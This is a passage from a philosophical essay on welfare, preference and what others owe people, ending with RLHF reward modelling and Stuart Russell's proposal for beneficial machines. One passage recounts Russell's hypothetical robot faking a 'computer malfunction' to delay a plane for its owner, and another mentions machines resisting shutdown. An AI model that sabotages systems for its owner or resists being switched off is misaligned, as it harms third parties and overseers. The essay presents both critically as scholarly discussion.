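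But these explanations don't resolve the second half of Sobel's dilemma. Suppose Alice's friends know that she would have a better time at the disco, and hide her car keys so that she can't get to the soup kitchen. If they say they did it for her, they may be right about her welfare, but she will think they ignored what mattered to her that evening. If people can knowingly choose what is worse for them, someone who promotes only their welfare will sometimes work against their considered choices. So a desire theorist who allows for self-sacrifice can't defend the promotion premise just by saying that promoting people's welfare means helping them get what they want.

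Heathwood's theory doesn't solve the problem about the cake either. If Desdemona's desire for fairness would remain stronger than her appetite however we cut the cake, an equal split is best for her and the whole cake is best for Iago. A compromise halfway between those two divisions still gives Iago three quarters.

### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it *for her own sake*. He thinks a desire involves four things: the person who has it, what she wants, how strongly she wants it, and whom she wants it for. He calls the last of these the desire's target. A woman who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake, not for hers. Her father could want the same result just as strongly in either case, so the difference must lie in the target.

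The difference can't always be that one of the desires is only a means to something else. You might want a friend's child to be safe for the child's sake or for your friend's sake, and want it non-instrumentally either way. Some desires may have no target, such as the desire for there to be beauty in the world. Barrett thinks we don't need to explain targets in terms of anything more basic, though he would accept a good explanation if someone found one.

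This deals with most of the examples. The well-wisher on the train wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit the well-wisher. Likewise, the father wants his sons to go to college for their sake. Desdemona wants the cake for her own sake but fairness for nobody's sake, so only her desire for the cake counts towards her welfare, and we can divide the cake equally.

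We could change the first case so that the well-wisher wants the stranger to recover for the *well-wisher's* sake. Barrett replies that if we make this desire realistic, perhaps by supposing that he felt a real connection with the stranger, it is no longer hard to believe that the recovery benefits the well-wisher. A parent might similarly ask a child to wear a helmet "for me". Without such a story, the desire seems bizarre, and desire theorists can treat it however they treat the desire to count blades of grass.

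The account may also seem circular, since wanting something for your own sake might just be wanting it as something good for you. Rosati and Fletcher have raised a similar objection to Darwall's definition. Barrett answers that we can want things for people's sake without thinking that they will benefit. A mother might tell her son that he is doing very well out of a life of villainy, but that she wants him to be a good man, for his sake, even if it makes him worse off. This case, like that of the mother who wants her son to confess, is a problem for Darwall but not for Barrett, who defines a person's welfare by what that person wants for her own sake.

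However, examples like this make it harder to see why other people should promote only welfare. Barrett describes wanting a friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed. She wants the ordinance for the sake of disadvantaged people in her community, so on his theory it wouldn't be good for her if it passed. Barrett thinks the ordinance is pointless and won't help anyone, but he wants it to pass for *her* sake. If his attitude makes sense, so would Ben's if he gave money to save the forest for Ruth's sake. Barrett's theory explains why saving the forest isn't good for Ruth, but her godfather may still have a reason to save it for her.

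Barrett's theory also doesn't explain why Ben has a reason to pay for the course. An egoist can accept that Ruth wants a successful career for her own sake and say that this gives only Ruth a reason. Some people also want something for their own sake but don't want anyone to help them with it, such as sailing round the world alone. Sobel thinks that succeeding in an aim like this can make a person's life go better, even though she would ask for nothing from others.

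### Letting people choose

Sobel thinks that Ruth should decide for herself whether the forest or her career gets the moral weight she is due. He calls this the autonomy principle. Each person chooses which of her concerns should count when we take her into account, provided that she is informed and understands how her answer will be combined with other people's. Her choice does not change how much weight she gets.

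The principle explains why Ruth would be annoyed with Ben. Sobel compares promoting only someone's welfare to a waiter who hears a customer order a salad, asks what she would want if health were no object, and brings her ice cream because that was her answer. The principle also avoids an odd implication of the view that we must always maximise welfare. On that view, someone alone on a desert island is morally required to do what is best for herself, even if she would rather do something else and nobody else is affected.

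As an alternative to the promotion premise, Sobel proposes that other people have reason to promote the things a person would choose to have counted. He doesn't claim that all of these things are part of her welfare. His principle still needs support, because it only covers how to use the share of moral concern that Ruth is due, and an egoist will say that Ben doesn't owe her a share. Sobel assumes that morality must take each person into account, and asks only how it should do so.

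There is also a problem about honesty, as Sobel recognises. Desdemona claims the whole cake because she wants all of it for herself. Someone who wanted only half might also claim the whole cake, because she could see that Iago would do the same and that this was the only way to end up with half. Sobel regards only the second person as voting strategically, but both make the same claim. Their claims would differ if Iago had a smaller appetite and claimed only three quarters. Desdemona would still claim everything, and splitting the difference would give her five eighths. The strategist would claim three quarters, which would get her exactly half. So to tell them apart, we need to know why they make their claims, or what they would claim in other circumstances.

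Sobel suggests that people should be able to withhold weight from any of their concerns, but not give weight to things they don't care about for their own sake. This would stop Ruth from asking for a yacht she doesn't want in order to bargain it away later. But suppose everyone in her town would rather save the forest than advance their careers, and each expects the others to support the forest. They might all withhold weight from the forest to favor their own careers. The town would then lose a forest that everyone would have chosen to save, even though nobody invented a desire. We could require people to know what everyone else is going to claim, but then each person's claim would depend on all the others, and it isn't clear that the claims would ever settle. Sobel says that people should have as much control as they can have without such problems. That seems sensible, but it might be much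 less control than the principle first seemed to allow.

Amartya Sen raises a different worry, about an idealist who is ready to give up all his own well-being for a cause. Sen thinks others still shouldn't ignore his well-being, even if doing so wouldn't harm the cause. Sobel finds this a powerful objection and suggests that a person's basic needs should always count, whatever concerns he puts forward. If Ruth chooses the forest over excellent coffee, we may ignore the coffee, but not her hunger. This seems right, but it complicates the idea that each person has a fixed share to direct as she likes. Either the idealist's needs use up part of his share, so he no longer controls all of it, or they count in addition to it, so he gets more than someone who spends her share on her own needs.

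Some people ask for nothing because they think they don't deserve anything, perhaps because their society has always treated them as second-class. Sobel doubts that their preferences are fully autonomous, so he wants to treat them differently from the idealist. We could also doubt that Ann's preferences are fully autonomous if, in her depression, she told Ben not to count her at all. But the idealist might use the same words. To decide whether to take Ann at her word, Ben would need to know whether she had stopped caring about her own life or had found something she cared about more.

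## Needs, urgency and preferences that others may discount

If an idealist tells everyone to ignore his interests, Sobel thinks we should still take account of his hunger, but not his wish for excellent coffee. But the coffee would also be good for him. Some benefits to a person therefore seem to give others much weaker reasons to act than other benefits do, so welfare may be too broad a guide to what others should promote, as well as too narrow.

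### The monument

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Scanlon describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference makes the man's claim on others for help with the monument as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

The example comes from Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975), a paper about how to compare what different people stand to gain and lose. Utilitarians need such comparisons, but Scanlon (2003, reprint) notes that other theorists do too, for example to tell whether people have equal shares or to defend a system of rights. He calls a standard of comparison subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. If we judge by how much the man would give up for his monument, we are using a subjective standard, and the monument ranks above the food. Scanlon thinks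 subjective standards often conflict with our intuitions about how urgent people's claims are, and that we seem to use objective ones in practice. On an objective standard, food can be urgent even for someone who would happily go without it.

Scanlon calls these standards of urgency criteria of well-being, but they differ from objective-list accounts of welfare. List theorists claim that certain things benefit a person, whereas someone who judges urgency claims that other people should give a certain weight to the person's getting something. She could therefore accept a desire theory of welfare.

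It is harder to say why we should use an objective standard. Scanlon finds the reasons "inconclusive and possibly circular". Suppose Ben says he should help the man to eat, but needn't help with the monument, because food is more urgent. If he then explains that food is more urgent because strangers ought to help each other get it, he assumes the duty he was trying to explain.

Ben could avoid the circle by saying that the monument would do the man less good than he thinks. Then Ben has less reason to help with it simply because less welfare is at stake. Or Ben could separate urgency from welfare by saying that the monument would be as good for the man as he thinks, but that other people have less reason to provide it.

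### The welfarist's reply

A welfarist, in the sense used here, thinks that the strength of other people's reasons to help a person depends only on how much better off the help would make him. She can accept most of what Scanlon says about urgency and explain it as a rule of thumb. Hunger is bad for nearly everyone, whatever their aims, and we can usually tell when someone is hungry. Devotion to a monument is rarer and harder to check, and people would have a motive to exaggerate it if they could get help that way. So we will usually do more good by giving priority to food than by asking people what they would sacrifice.

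She can also point out that strangers are better at providing some benefits than other benefits. A loaf of bread from a stranger is as nourishing as one from a friend, but the man may value his monument partly because he and his fellow believers built it themselves.

These explanations probably cover most real cases. To test whether they cover all of them, suppose that Idris has worked on a monument for thirty years. Ben has a spare block of stone and some spare food, and nobody else can supply either. Idris isn't exaggerating how much the monument matters to him, and on the right theory of welfare, whatever it is, finishing it would do more for his life than eating properly this winter. In one situation, Idris has all the stone he needs but not enough to eat, and he asks Ben for food. In the other, he has enough to eat but needs one more block, and he asks for the stone.

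Idris would lose more if Ben refused the stone than if Ben refused the food, but many people would think it was worse to refuse the food. The welfarist can't explain this by what is usually at stake, because we have specified what is at stake in this case, and Ben is equally able to provide either. She also can't appeal to the special importance of helping people who are badly off, since Idris would be worse off without the stone than without the food.

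Her best reply is that we haven't really imagined the case. We all know what hunger is like, but few of us have spent thirty years on anything, and it takes some effort to think of food as mattering less. This reply has some force. If we dwell on the thirty years, and on the block lying unused in the garden, it begins to seem very mean of Ben to keep it. But the welfarist needs this to be *worse* than letting Idris go hungry, and it doesn't obviously seem so.

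The promotion premise implies only that Ben has some reason to give Idris the stone. This seems right, so the example doesn't refute the premise. It does cast doubt on the further claim that the strength of other people's reasons always matches the size of the benefit.

We should also distinguish how much help Ben should give from what form it should take. Suppose Idris lacks both the food and the stone, and Ben has decided to give him one of them. If Idris is in no danger and asks for the stone, it would be odd for Ben to insist on giving him the food because food is more urgent. Sobel draws a similar distinction between the size of a person's share of help and how she uses it. Even if urgency determines how much we should give Idris, his good or his choice might determine what we should give him.

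Sobel discusses a related example of Sen's. Sen thinks a society may have a special responsibility to see that nobody starves or goes without treatment for a serious but curable illness, but that it needn't be equally protective of someone's aim to put up a statue to a hero. He offers this as a reason to attend to people's well-being instead of everything they aim at. Sobel replies that it is instead a reason to attend to their basic needs. If the statue would do more for someone's life than the treatment would, a concern for that person's well-being favours the statue.

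Sobel's desert island objection also applies to basic needs. A consequentialist who treated basic needs as the only moral concern would have to tell the islander to put them before things that mattered more to her. But this is a problem only if urgency also governs what a person should do for herself. If urgency concerns only what people can claim from each other, it doesn't apply to the islander.

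### One notion for three roles

In his 1996 lecture, Scanlon gives a more general account of why people's welfare does not determine their claims on others. He denies that a single notion of well-being can guide all three of a person's own choices, her benefactors' decisions and moral argument, and thinks the belief that one can may be left over from hedonism. If people had reason to seek only pleasure for themselves, and morality required them only to promote the pleasure of others, one notion would play all three roles. Philosophers who give up hedonism may still expect some other notion to do so.

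Scanlon argues that the notion of well-being is of little use in the first role. He can explain why he listens to music by saying that he enjoys it. It would be strange to add that a life with enjoyment is better, which is true but isn't what makes enjoyment worth having. He calls well-being an "inclusive good", made up of things that are good in their own right. People also don't usually need to know exactly what counts as part of their own well-being. Someone who loves her family doesn't need to work out how much she benefits from helping them.

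Scanlon argues that giving up comfort now feels like a sacrifice whether a person does it for her own later health or for a friend. In each case she gives up something she has reason to want now for something she judges more important. He is responding to the idea that well-being matters to a person's choices because gains in it can fully make up for losses in it. On that view, she makes a real sacrifice when she gives up comfort for a friend, but not when she does so for better health later.

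The notion of welfare is more useful to a benefactor, because he acts in order to benefit someone. Scanlon imagines a wealthy benefactor who saves Venice for Scanlon's sake, knowing that Scanlon wants it to survive. This is odd, since the reasons for saving Venice have nothing to do with Scanlon. But even a benefactor may have aims other than promoting someone's welfare. Scanlon thinks that if someone has good reason to become a labour organiser, although she will be worse off overall, her friends may have reason to help her.

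He thinks that in moral argument we use measures that moral ideas have already shaped. John Rawls compares people's shares of "primary social goods", such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Sen looks at what people are able to do and be, for instance whether they can stay healthy and take part in social life. By either measure, two people can be equally well off even if one is much happier and more successful. This is no objection to Rawls or Sen, who were trying to measure only what social institutions are responsible for providing.

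Scanlon also argues that we can't start from well-being when we choose moral principles for everyone, because what makes a person's life go well depends largely on her main aims, and we don't yet know what those are. We could adopt a principle that tells us to promote people's success in whatever worthwhile aims they turn out to have, or we could choose principles about more specific kinds of help that everyone has reason to want. Since people are plausibly responsible for their own aims, choosing between these two approaches is already a moral decision. Scanlon doesn't think this makes the justification circular, because we can assume other moral ideas as long as we don't assume the principle we are trying to justify.

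This suggests an answer to the worry about circularity in his earlier paper. We could say that food is urgent because everyone needs it whatever they choose to do with their lives, whereas Idris chose to take on his monument and can't expect strangers to bear the cost. This relies on an idea about responsibility, but it doesn't assume that strangers ought to provide food.

Scanlon's conclusions are mostly about duties. He thinks we must avoid harming people and must relieve their pain when we can do so without great sacrifice, but he doubts that these duties derive from a general duty to promote well-being. He admits that he may be wrong. Even if he is right, Ben could have some reason to lend Ann his cello without having a duty to do so.

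Rodogno (2007), in *On the Importance of Well-being*, defends against Scanlon the view that well-being matters in moral theory because it matters to the person whose well-being it is. He notes that Scanlon moves from the importance of well-being to the importance of the *concept* of well-being. Scanlon tests the concept by asking whether it helps us understand why enjoyment and the other components of well-being are important, and whether it matters where the concept's boundary lies. Rodogno argues that these tests are inappropriate, at least on the reading Scanlon prefers, and that Scanlon's conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that well-being is an inclusive good.

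It seems that something can be important to people who rarely think about it in those terms. A man may worry about his knee, his cough and his poor sleep without thinking about his health in general, but his health still matters to him. So Scanlon may be right about how people deliberate, but that wouldn't show that their well-being is unimportant to them.

But Rodogno's defence wouldn't by itself give Ben a reason. Rodogno defends the claim that well-being should be important in moral theory *only if* it is important to the person concerned. He leaves open whether its importance to her is also enough.

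### Malevolent preferences

Dennis wants the bakery next door to go out of business only because he dislikes the baker. If the council is deciding whether to renew the bakery's licence, most people would say it should give his preference no weight at all, not just too little to affect the result.

Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, agreed. Sobel reports that Harsanyi for some time wanted to exclude only malevolent preferences before adding up what people want. We could justify excluding Dennis's preference by arguing either that the bakery's failure wouldn't be good for him, or that it would be good for him but that this gives nobody else a reason to bring it about.

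Scanlon could give the first justification up to a point. He thinks that success in an aim makes a person's life better only if the aim is worth pursuing, and ruining a baker isn't a worthwhile aim. But he also thinks that enjoyment can make a life better, and Dennis would enjoy watching the bakery close.

Harsanyi can't easily give the first justification, because he accepted "preference autonomy", the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If Dennis would still want the bakery to fail after careful thought, its failure is good for him by this criterion. So when Harsanyi excludes the preference, he is restricting which benefits count morally, not correcting a mistake about what benefits Dennis. Robert Goodin also restricts which benefits count. He thinks that we offend against people's dignity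 and self-respect if we let others' mean motives influence social decisions. That seems a good reason to ignore Dennis's preference, but it concerns the baker's dignity, not Dennis's welfare.

We can ignore Dennis's preference and still care about his distress. If he lies awake every night because the bakery is thriving, his doctor has a reason to help him sleep, and a friend has a reason to help him get over his dislike. Yet it is hard to believe that anyone has even a slight reason to relieve his distress by closing the bakery. This is awkward for the promotion premise, because closing the bakery would promote his peace of mind just as surely as the doctor's help would. A defender of the premise can insist that there is a slight reason, which the harm to the baker always outweighs. Otherwise, she has to restrict the premise so that Dennis's distress gives people reasons to end it in some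 ways but not in others.

### External preferences

Sobel says that by 1988 Harsanyi was following Ronald Dworkin very closely and wanted to widen the exclusion to all of a person's "external" preferences, meaning her preferences about which goods and opportunities other people should have. This rules out kind preferences as well as spiteful ones.

Dworkin objected that counting these preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Suppose Ann and Carl both want to borrow Ben's cello, and Carl's desire has a strength of 6 while Ann's has a strength of 5. Ann also has two friends who don't play but would like her to have the cello, each with a strength of 1. If we add up everyone's preferences, Ann wins by 7 to 6 because more people are fond of her.

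Excluding external preferences would also help Desdemona. Her wish that Iago have half the cake is external, and if we leave it out, her appetite for the whole cake counts as much as his.

Sobel reads Harsanyi as saying that satisfying an external preference may well affect a person's well-being, but that the preference makes no moral demand on others. On another reading, we might exclude the friends' preferences because they want Ann to get the cello for her sake, and it isn't good for *them* if she does. Scanlon's remarks about families suggest that Sobel's reading is better. He says that we wouldn't be good friends or family members if we didn't feel a loss to them as a loss to us.

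Suppose a hospital has one bed left and two equally sick children need it. One has a large and loving family, and the other is an orphan. It would be terrible for the family to lose their child, but surely the orphan shouldn't have less chance of the bed because nobody would grieve for him. If the family's child dies, though, their grief gives the neighbours a reason to bring them meals and sit with them. So the family's good does give other people reasons, but plausibly the hospital shouldn't use it to choose between the children. That is a principle about fairness, and it is compatible with any theory of what is good for the family.

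### Expensive tastes

Leo has acquired a taste for caviar. Satisfying this preference seems to do him some good, since he wants caviar, enjoys it, and does nothing wrong by eating it. But critics fear that if we try to promote people's welfare, those with expensive tastes will get an unjustly large share of resources. Sobel traces this objection to Scanlon and Rawls.

Suppose a fund has £120 a week to divide between Leo and his neighbour Mabel. Leo gains one unit of welfare from every £10, and Mabel, who likes tea and buns, gains one from every £2. To make them equally well off, the fund must give Leo £100 and Mabel £20, for ten units each. That seems unfair to Mabel, but it results from the aim of making people *equally* well off. If the fund aimed to produce as much welfare as possible, it would give Leo nothing and all £120 to Mabel, who would gain sixty units.

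So the objection doesn't challenge the promotion premise. We can accept that the caviar is good for Leo and that this gives everyone some reason to provide it, while still holding that the money would usually do more good elsewhere. Sobel also points out that the objection concerns only the size of people's shares. If the fund gives Leo and Mabel £60 each and Leo spends all of his on caviar, Mabel has no complaint.

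Many people would say that Leo should bear the cost because he is responsible for his own tastes. This is plausible for someone who took up caviar to impress his clients, but less so for Leo, who got his taste by eating what there was. Most of us would think that Leo has a much weaker claim to help than a woman whose illness means that she can digest only one kind of food, which costs as much as caviar. Yet he didn't choose his taste any more than she chose her illness. The obvious explanation is that without help she would go hungry, while he would only have duller dinners. The welfarist can agree, since the woman also has far more welfare at stake. We need an unusual case like Idris's to distinguish the welfarist's explanation from Scanlon's.

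### Welfare as an aim of policy

A government that wants to promote welfare has to do so for citizens who disagree about what welfare is. In a 2015 article, *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius argue that it should go by the standards of the people it is trying to benefit. It should promote pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. They call this view pragmatic subjectivism, but it isn't a subjectivist theory of welfare, and people who accept an objective list can agree with it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

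1. A government should respect its citizens, and so shouldn't impose on them a view of their own good that they don't share.
2. If it based its policies on any one theory of welfare, it would impose that theory on citizens who reject it.
3. So, whichever theory is true, it should promote what its citizens see as good for them.

Haybron and Tiberius want governments to promote people's "personal welfare values", the values they themselves see as bearing on their well-being, rather than simply whatever they prefer. Ruth's wish to save the rain forest wouldn't count if she didn't think that saving it would benefit her, although the wish could count on Sobel's autonomy principle. If Ann in her depression told us not to count her playing, it would still count on Haybron and Tiberius's standard, because she still sees it as good for her.

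Idris sees his monument as good for him, so their standard seems to count it too. This needn't conflict with what Scanlon says about urgency. Haybron and Tiberius assume that governments may sometimes aim at well-being, and ask which conception of it governments should use, not how much each citizen can claim. A government could ensure, as a matter of justice, that everyone had enough to eat, and consult people's own values in deciding what else to provide. But if it also used those values to measure what it owed people, Idris could increase his claim on his fellow citizens just by caring more about his monument.

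The standard would also need some restriction, because Dennis might sincerely regard the baker's ruin as part of his own good. Respect for the baker could justify that restriction, just as respect for citizens is the basis for the first line of the argument.

A list theorist may object that a government following this advice will sometimes miss chances to make people better off. If knowledge is good for Tom whether or not he values it, a ministry that leaves him to his own standards does less for him than it could. Haybron and Tiberius can accept this, because their argument is about how governments should treat people and does not assume that people are always right about their own good. The argument also has less force against private individuals. If Ben tries to interest Tom in geology on the train, Tom can go back to his newspaper, but he cannot as easily ignore a ministry, especially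 one that is spending his taxes.

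## What an AI system can learn from stated preferences

A government that wants to act on its citizens' own values has to find out what they are, most obviously by asking. AI developers do something similar when they train a system on the choices people make when asked. The result is a value learner, a system that infers what to pursue from evidence about what people prefer or value. What a person prefers, what is good for her and what others should do for her can all differ. If a system learns only what people say they prefer, does it learn these differences too?

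Many researchers don't separate the three. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on "value alignment", the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. Most of these papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. The papers are much-cited and date from 2016 to 2024, so they may not reflect the latest work, but later researchers have built on many of them.

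### From choices to a score

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. When developers use it to train a chatbot, it goes roughly like this:

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developers fit a score, r, to these choices, so that the answers people tend to pick have higher scores.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

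To fit the score, developers usually rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains it by comparing options to players in a game. Each player's ability is fixed, but chance affects every game, so the better player sometimes loses. In the version given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each option has a strength p, and the probability that a judge picks x over y is p(x)/(p(x) + p(y)). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, so that p = exp(r), this becomes:

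P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

How often people pick x over y depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, people pick each option half the time. If x is one point ahead, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, 88%.

Suppose someone picks x over y in 88 cases out of 100. We can use the formula to calculate how probable these choices would be for any given difference in score. We choose the difference that makes them most probable, which is the one that gives x a probability of 88%. Solving the formula for that difference gives ln(0.88/0.12), or about 1.99. Developers can't do this separately for every pair of answers a chatbot might give, so they train a neural network to assign scores, and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic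 regression on differences in reward.

So far, r only predicts choices. In the last step, the developers use it as a reward. The chatbot produces answers, the network scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the score a surrogate for the true reward and says researchers tacitly assume that the behaviour with the best score would also be the best by the true reward.

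### What the choices leave open

We could add 100 to every score without changing any predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a score by tests such as how well it predicts new choices, rather than reading it as an absolute measure of how good something is. It also follows, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), that if people have compared poems with poems and computer programs with programs, but never a poem with a program, the data give us no basis for calling a particular poem better than a particular program.

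According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different features of the options stand out in each comparison. No set of scores can fit these choices. People also get tired, misread instructions and disagree with each other. If 60% of people pick x, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 60% may strongly prefer it while the other 40% strongly dislike it. When each person answers only once, the same score fits both cases.

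What we learn also depends on what we ask. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging their quality as answers, for instance how well they follow the instructions. Someone could think a chatbot's letter asking for money to build a monument is excellent without wanting the monument built. In another of their examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. We may learn from this what the users would enjoy, but not whether they think such a chatbot would be good, all things considered.

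Developers could deal with many of these problems by asking better questions and using better statistics. We can suppose they have done so and that r now measures how strongly each person prefers one thing to another.

### Preference, welfare and claims

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give. Ana wants to build a monument to her god, as Idris did. Ben has lost his job and isn't eating properly, though he is in no danger. The foundation repeatedly asks each of them to choose between the grant and the same alternative, a week by the sea. It varies the details of the questions because people who hear exactly the same question twice tend to repeat their answer. Ana chooses a grant for her monument 88% of the time, so the monument scores about 1.99 higher than the holiday. Ben chooses a grant for food 73% of the time, so food scores about 0.99 higher than the holiday.

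We should distinguish three quantities here:

- r is how strongly a person prefers the grant to the holiday.
- w is how much better for her the grant would be.
- c is her claim on others, the weight that her getting the grant instead of the holiday should have in what other people do.

The foundation's questions give direct evidence only about r. The examples below show this with different views about w and c that fit the same answers. We invented the figures for w and c, and we assume that all three quantities can be measured on one scale.

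| View | Ana's monument | Ben's food | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare matches preference, and claims match welfare | r = 1.99, w = 1.99, c = 1.99 | r = 0.99, w = 0.99, c = 0.99 | Ana's |
| The monument would do Ana less good than she thinks | r = 1.99, w = 0.50, c = 0.50 | r = 0.99, w = 0.99, c = 0.99 | Ben's |
| The monument would do Ana as much good as she thinks, but food is more urgent | r = 1.99, w = 1.99, c = 0.50 | r = 0.99, w = 0.99, c = 0.99 | Ben's |
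| People have reason to promote only their own good | r = 1.99, w = 1.99, c = 0 | r = 0.99, w = 0.99, c = 0 | Neither |

A desire theorist who is also a utilitarian might hold the first view. An objective-list theorist who sees little value in monuments might hold the second. Scanlon's remarks about urgency suggest the third, and an egoist would hold the fourth. All four predict that Ana will pick the monument 88% of the time and Ben the food 73% of the time, because w and c don't appear in the formula. If the foundation asked ten thousand more questions of the same kind, it could estimate the percentages more precisely, but the four views would still fit them equally well.

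### One grant to give

Suppose the foundation has built its system to maximise the sum of the scores, and that whoever misses out on the grant gets the holiday. Compared with the holiday, the monument raises Ana's score by 1.99 and the food raises Ben's by 0.99. So the system funds the monument, which makes the sum one point higher than funding the food would. Adding 100 to all of Ana's scores wouldn't change this, since it would raise her score by the same amount whoever got the grant.

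If the result is supposed to be what the foundation *ought* to do, the calculation relies on several assumptions:

1. Ana and Ben answer sincerely and choose in the way the formula describes, so that the percentages reflect how strongly they prefer the grants.
2. One point of r stands for the same strength of preference in Ana as in Ben.
3. Getting what they prefer is good for them in proportion to how strongly they prefer it (w = r).
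4. The foundation has a reason to promote what is good for them, and its reason is exactly as strong as the benefit is large (c = w).
5. The foundation should satisfy the larger total of claims. It shouldn't draw lots, for example, or give priority to whoever is worse off.
6. Nobody else has a claim that bears on the decision.

The foundation could replace lines 3 and 4 with the single assumption that people's claims match their preferences, whether or not satisfying those preferences benefits them. Sobel's autonomy principle is similar in that it lets Ruth put forward the forest instead of her career. But this assumption still goes beyond what Ana and Ben have told the foundation.

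Line 1 is unreliable if people know how the system works. Ana could increase her chances by picking the monument every time, since the formula gives a probability of 100% only if the difference in score is infinite. Desdemona lost most of the cake by answering honestly, and this method also rewards people for exaggerating.

Line 2 is harder to check than it looks. Tan and colleagues describe a more general version of the formula, which multiplies the difference in strength of preference by a number β that represents how reliably a person picks what she prefers. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β increases, she more often picks the option she prefers. Her choices between two options determine only the product of β and the difference. If Ana's β is twice Ben's, her 1.99 and his 0.99 represent almost the same strength of preference. If it is three times Ben's, he cares more about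 the food than she does about the monument. Such gaps in β are plausible, since Ana may have been certain about her monument for years while Ben is worried and sleeping badly.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar problem in 1871. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another without anybody being able to discover this (quoted in Russell 2019, *Human Compatible*). If a pinprick is as bad for someone as a lollipop is good, she will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick whether the amounts are 1 and −1 or 1,000 and −1,000, so her choice doesn't reveal how strongly she feels. Russell, a computer scientist, is less pessimistic because he thinks people's scales of feeling probably don't differ by very large factors. He suggests comparing them by looking at how people's brains respond, or by using a shared experience as a common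 unit, such as five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge.

These suggestions would help, but we would still need a reason to think that five minutes in the lounge is equally bad for everyone. It may be much worse for a woman about to miss her sister's wedding than for a man with a good novel. Tan and colleagues think some of these comparisons are possible. If one person would find a mask inconvenient and another would become seriously ill without it, we should obviously give more weight to the second person's preference. But they think any such comparison needs a normative justification that utility theory can't provide by itself.

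Most developers fit one score to everyone's choices together, so they don't face this problem in the form the foundation does. If each person reliably picks what she prefers, three people who slightly prefer x will outweigh two who desperately want y. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that a method like this can behave like "a hidden social welfare function", a rule for combining people's interests that nobody openly adopted. It makes the same criticism of direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains the chatbot on people's choices without fitting a separate score, but still doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

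### Russell's proposal

Russell's main concern is that a very capable machine given the wrong fixed objective may pursue it regardless of what we say, and resist our attempts to switch it off. He proposes that machines should have no objective except to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that they should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that their ultimate evidence should be human behaviour, which includes much more than what people say when asked. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let us correct it, because an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it is doing something we don't want.

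This seems a good answer to the problem Russell starts from. But the claim that machines should realise human preferences concerns r, not w. Russell asks us to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life we might lead, and saying which we prefer. Preferences in this sense cover everything we care about, including, in Ruth's case, saving the forest. Russell concludes that his machines will be "beneficial to humans", but a machine that saved the forest for Ruth wouldn't necessarily benefit her. The machine might still be doing the right thing, for the reasons Sobel gives.

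Russell calls these machines "purely altruistic" because they attach no value to their own well-being or existence. But this leaves open which people they should serve. Russell considers a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. When Harriet's meeting with the UN secretary-general clashes with her anniversary dinner, Robbie arranges a "computer malfunction" that delays the secretary-general's plane. Robbie would take other people into account if Harriet cared about them, but if she doesn't, Russell thinks no set of rules is likely to contain a clever machine loyal only to her.

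He therefore prefers machines that give everyone's preferences equal weight, and appeals to a theorem of Harsanyi's. As Tan and colleagues state it, if every person's preferences and the machine's all obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the machine prefers x to y whenever everybody does, then the machine must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. This result is important, but it doesn't determine the weights. The loyal Robbie also satisfies the condition, because whenever everybody prefers x to y, Harriet does too. It gives Harriet a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

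Harsanyi gives another argument for equal weights. Someone who might turn out to be any member of the population, and who doesn't mind taking risks, should assign the same probability to being each member. This is a reasonable way to make an impartial decision. But an egoist will say that he knows who he is and has no reason to decide as if he didn't.

The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. Russell gives an example of two children whose beliefs differ. Alice is sure it will rain and wants to go to the cinema, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both will be happy with a plan to go to the cinema if it rains and to the beach if it doesn't, since each expects to get their way. In effect, the plan gives more weight to the preferences of whichever child turns out to be right about the weather. This may be a sensible way to get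 them to agree, but it would be strange to think that being better at predicting the weather gives a child a stronger claim to an outing.

A machine that gave everyone equal weight might not be much use to its owner. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and her robot Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for it. This is practical, but paying for a robot doesn't make Harriet's dinner any better for her, or her preference for it any stronger. If her payment gives her a stronger claim on Robbie, that is because of what people are entitled to do with things they buy. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists comparing different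 people's preferences among the open problems for his approach.

### Kind and malicious preferences

Another open problem concerns people who care, for better or worse, about how other people are doing. Russell divides a person's preferences into those for her own "intrinsic well-being", such as warmth, food and safety, and those about the well-being of others. He admits that philosophers dispute whether we can separate these neatly. In his simplest model there are only two people, who could be Ana and Ben. Let *a* be Ana's intrinsic well-being and *b* be Ben's, and suppose that each of them cares about the other to some degree, *k*:

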